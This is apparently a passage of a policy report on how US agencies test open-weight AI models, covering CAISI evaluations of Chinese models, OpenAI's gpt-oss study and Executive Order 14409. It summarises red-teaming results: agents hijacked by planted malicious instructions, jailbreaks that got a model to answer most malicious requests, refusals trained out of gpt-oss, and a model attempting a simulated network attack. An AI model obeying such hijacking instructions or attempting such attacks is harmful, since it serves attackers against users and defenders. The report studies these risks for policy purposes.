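The AI Action Plan discusses evaluations in several places, for different purposes. The passage on national security is closest to the old safety agenda. It asks CAISI to test the most advanced models with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasons that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

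NTIA had also wanted the leading models tested, to give officials early warning and time to decide whether to restrict publication of their weights. Under the plan, officials use the tests to learn what capabilities hostile governments may soon have and to prepare defences. The same test could serve both purposes, but the plan doesn't include a decision about restricting weights.

The White House also wants CAISI to examine adversaries' models for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence", especially where American companies use them in critical infrastructure. In a separate passage, it asks CAISI to research whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. An American bank might decide against using a Chinese model after a bad result, but the developer could still publish the model, and the plan does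 not propose to ban Americans from downloading it.

The plan's section on building an "evaluations ecosystem" is mostly about whether AI works. NIST would publish guidance so that agencies can test systems for their own missions, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would pay for secure places to test new systems in fields such as farming and health care. The plan comes closest to giving test results legal force where it suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A medical regulator might then rely on a test of a diagnostic system. The suggestion creates no new power over the publication of weights.

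| | 2023 executive order | 2024 NTIA report | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, who report to Commerce | Government and outside researchers | CAISI with developers and other agencies |
| Is it compulsory? | Reporting is, above a computing threshold | Mostly not; possible audits of some closed models | No |
| What are results for? | Informing the government about risks and reliability | Checking risks against set thresholds | Preparing defences, assessing rivals, helping agencies use AI |
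| What follows a bad result? | Nothing specified | Possible limits on weights, or other measures | Nothing specified |

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, thirteen days after the plan. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The plan is unlikely to have caused the release, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in March that an open-weight model was coming. Shortly after R1 appeared, he had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In July he postponed the model for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once it released them.

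In one of the studies behind the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model could become in the hands of a skilled and well-funded attacker. They trained versions of it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. They let the biology version search the web and trained the cybersecurity version on simulated hacking challenges. Then they compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's.

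The altered versions generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology they did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some tests, but the researchers did not think the difference was large enough for publication to substantially advance what was already available. In cybersecurity they added little. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish.

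The design addresses the main weakness of testing an open-weight model as released, which is that users can modify it. Executive Order 14110 had defined dangerous models partly by what someone could "easily" modify them to do, and OpenAI tested a more demanding version of that idea. The comparison with other open-weight models measures marginal risk, so it has the weakness NTIA had noticed, because each new release raises the baseline for the next.

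OpenAI chose the tests, the danger level and the comparison models, and decided whether to release the model, although outside experts reviewed its method. As of August 2025, no federal rule required OpenAI to run the study or wait for the government's opinion. A developer with less money or less caution could have published a similar model without such tests.

### Did policy reverse?

The White House presented the plan as a break with Biden's policy. The introduction refers to his "dangerous actions", and a later passage claims that his order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Companies training very large models had to notify the government in 2024, but that requirement was gone by mid-2025. NTIA proposed thresholds for restricting open models in 2024, and a year later the White House asked it to help small businesses adopt them. Semafor reports that the Biden administration had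 a reputation for being less friendly to open models.

But under Biden, NTIA had also advised against restrictions, for reasons the plan largely repeats, and the diffusion rule had exempted published weights from export controls. Both administrations relied on voluntary agreements to test the leading models. The plan's introduction also includes a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", which is similar to NTIA's position.

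Little changed for a developer with a finished model, who could publish the weights in both 2024 and 2025 without federal approval. The reversal was in how the government planned to respond if the evidence changed. NTIA opposed restrictions on the models then available and designed a procedure for reconsidering that position. The White House kept the advice against restrictions and some of the testing, but left out the thresholds and the list of possible responses. How much was lost depends on whether a Democratic administration would ever have built the procedure. No agency had set a danger threshold by the time Biden left office.

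### What if a test finds something dangerous?

The plan does not say what officials should do if a developer releases a model's weights despite a warning from CAISI. For example, CAISI might test an American model shortly before release and find that it would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. CAISI would presumably tell the developer, which might delay or cancel the release but could also go ahead. Critics of open models had long worried about misuse, and their objection to the plan is strongest here. Since the government funds this testing to get early warnings, it should decide in advance how to respond to them, particularly when the developer cannot undo the release.

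Supporters reply that if the United States restricted American weights, users who want an open-weight model would download one from DeepSeek or another Chinese developer, so the danger would remain and American influence would shrink. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told FedScoop that the administration had made the "right call". He argued that restrictions could hold back innovation, and that supporting open models lets the United States help shape global norms instead of having others dictate them.

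The reply is strong when a Chinese model with the same dangerous capability is already public, because a restriction would then hurt American developers considerably and protect almost nobody. It is much weaker when the American model is ahead, because publication would give the capability to everyone, including Chinese developers. The plan's own argument for testing depends on American models being ahead. If they show what adversaries will have later, publishing the weights of the most advanced ones would let adversaries have them immediately. The White House could answer that companies mostly keep those models closed, as OpenAI did with o3, but that is a commercial choice they could reverse.

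The plan's biosecurity section contains one partial response to a biological threat. It would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of relying on institutions' word. NTIA had listed controls on materials as an alternative to restricting weights. Such controls work whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. But the purchasing rule would not bind buyers outside federally funded research, and screening DNA orders does not prevent cyberattacks, which may require only a model and a computer.

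## How the government has tested open-weight models since the plan

### CAISI's first tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the AI Action Plan called for such studies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

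The differences in security were larger. CAISI ran the models as agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the leading American models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

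Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as advice to buyers, arguing that they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result supports his argument, at least for a company that wants to build agents on a DeepSeek model. The jailbreak result is less relevant to the risks of publishing weights, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, American or Chinese, can train it not to refuse requests.

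CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require an agent. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

Among the open-weight models in the score table, Kimi beat the American model, gpt-oss, on seven of eight benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, it scored 56% to gpt-oss's 43%. The American lead was therefore in closed models. A company that needed to run a model on its own machines could find a Chinese one that did better on most of these tests, but a month after release, Kimi had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had a month after its own release.

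### Turning scores into months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time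 and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI found that V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, an American model about eight months older. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro matched models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included PortBench, an unpublished benchmark of rewriting programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

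An unpublished test is useful because its answers cannot have been in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot check it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That answers the suspicion that an American agency might pick tests a Chinese model would fail, though people could still disagree about which skills the set should include. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. One result favoured DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones.

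### Is the gap closing?

The next report covered GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By those dates, the gap was six months overall and four months in cyber.

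These gaps are estimates of what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time officials have before a capability in closed models reaches open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimates for the same two models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short hacking tasks and a longer simulated attack on a company network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
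|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
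| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's overall figures of eight months and then six do not establish that the gap has narrowed, because they come from different sets of tests. The V4 Pro evaluation included abstract reasoning, where the model scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, and the GLM-5.2 report lists no test of that kind. Leaving out abstract reasoning could shorten the measured gap without any Chinese model improving. The four-month figure covers only cyber, so it cannot be compared with the overall figure of eight.

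The estimates are also coarse, because each one depends on which American model is closest in ability and when its developer released it. A small change in score can move the estimated gap by months. Each estimate also describes only one model from one company. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro.

AISI has better evidence of a trend in cyber capability, because it kept a fixed set of 70 short tasks to compare models over time. It found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months, and that the two newer models trailed by four to seven months across all its tests. But both newer models matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and it warned that it could not predict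 from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them.

### What CAISI leaves untested

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

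CAISI ran these tests only on the model with its trained refusals in place, and acknowledged that the results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. OpenAI had trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before testing it, and the government would learn more about a published model by doing the same.

CAISI's capability scores also describe a model working alone, so they do not show how much it would help a person. Uplift studies measure that help, and NIST says the centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

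The government had a chance to test Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, before its weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Its main benchmark, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and scores how far they get towards a full attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 21%, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

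The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulation had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

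This finding, four days before the planned publication date, was the kind of early warning NTIA had wanted, but neither government could make a Chinese company wait. In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

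### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

By then the administration had resumed testing American models before release, mainly because of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) says the model "sparked a new cybersecurity panic". However, two unnamed sources described a plan for Pentagon-led testing of AI for government use, and one of them said the plan predated the model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Commerce made new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, while the White House considered an order on vetting new models.

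Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and gives the government 60 days to define it. Officials must develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Biden's order used computing power to decide who had to report, whereas Trump's order uses only cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify.

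Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

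Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The word "publication" seems to cover releasing open weights. A model that crosses the NSA's threshold therefore gets a label, but its developer may still release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

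According to the same analysis, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So officials had been willing to go beyond voluntary cooperation for a closed model. With an open-weight model, a similar demand would have to come before the weights were published to have much effect.

### A framework that few people have read

Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. That distinction reportedly comes from the order's implementing framework, which the White House has kept private. A White House official told reporters the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August staff went through it with companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

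Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people familiar with those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed-source models that perform at the state of the art and could endanger national security, and it does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. It reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026) described it in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* as covering open-weight models made by American companies.

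The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports from unnamed sources that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A few days later, an official told WIRED that open models would be included once they reach the frontier. By that account, the government is leaving them out for now because they are less capable. But the definition requires a model to be closed-source, so the White House would have to rewrite it when an open-weight model caught up.

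Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) gives another argument for the exemption, that companies trying to catch the leaders will face fewer obstacles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. But some in the industry told Fortune that the exemption could hurt open-weight developers, because customers may prefer models the government has reviewed. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

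The safety objection is stronger, since a developer cannot withdraw published weights. An American company could give the government 30 days with an open-weight model before publishing it as easily as with a closed one. Because the review is voluntary, letting these companies take part would place little burden on them. The best reply is that companies can come to be expected to join a voluntary review, and a small developer may not be able to afford the secure storage and access logs that the framework reportedly requires.

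The secrecy drew criticism from both parties. Neil Chilson, who had opposed Biden's reporting rule, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request. The administration's defenders cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules, since the preview largely left out open-source developers. One exception was Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open weights, whose staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

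The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As of December 2026, the evidence for the exemption, and for the prospect of ending it, therefore still comes from unnamed sources.

### Should the United States restrict Chinese open weights?

A voluntary framework could not have covered the Chinese developers, as Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The article also lists stronger measures that officials had considered. One was an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce weighed restrictions through supply-chain rules or the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence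 to supply. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered only advising against Chinese models. A reported Commerce draft went no further, but in July 2026 an unnamed senior official did not rule out executive action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*.

Export controls work poorly once a model's weights are public. They can deny Moonshot American chips, which might slow its next model, but they cannot remove Kimi K3 from the computers that already have it. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might deter an American cloud company from dealing with it directly, but would do less to stop a programmer from downloading a copy from someone else.

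Supply-chain rules fit better because they govern what American businesses may use. CAISI's agent tests measure how easily a model can be hijacked, and these rules could keep easily hijacked models out of banks and power companies. They would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using a model to write exploits, the danger CAISI's exploit tests address, because a criminal group with its own copy of the weights would ignore them.

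The industry responded quickly to reports of a possible ban. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, bases its argument on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. Anthropic, which some had accused of wanting a ban to protect its closed models, replied that it had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead. A ban on Chinese models would not necessarily impede those developers and might bring them customers, but it would hurt American companies that build on Chinese weights. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also appealed to Congress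 in December.

China may restrict the supply of open-weight models first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring their public release. In October Beijing proposed export controls on AI, which *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from CNAS, describes as a potential shift away from its long support for open-weight models. The draft is milder than that title suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. But if China held back its best models, American officials could no longer assume that anyone denied an American open-weight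 model would download a Chinese one instead.
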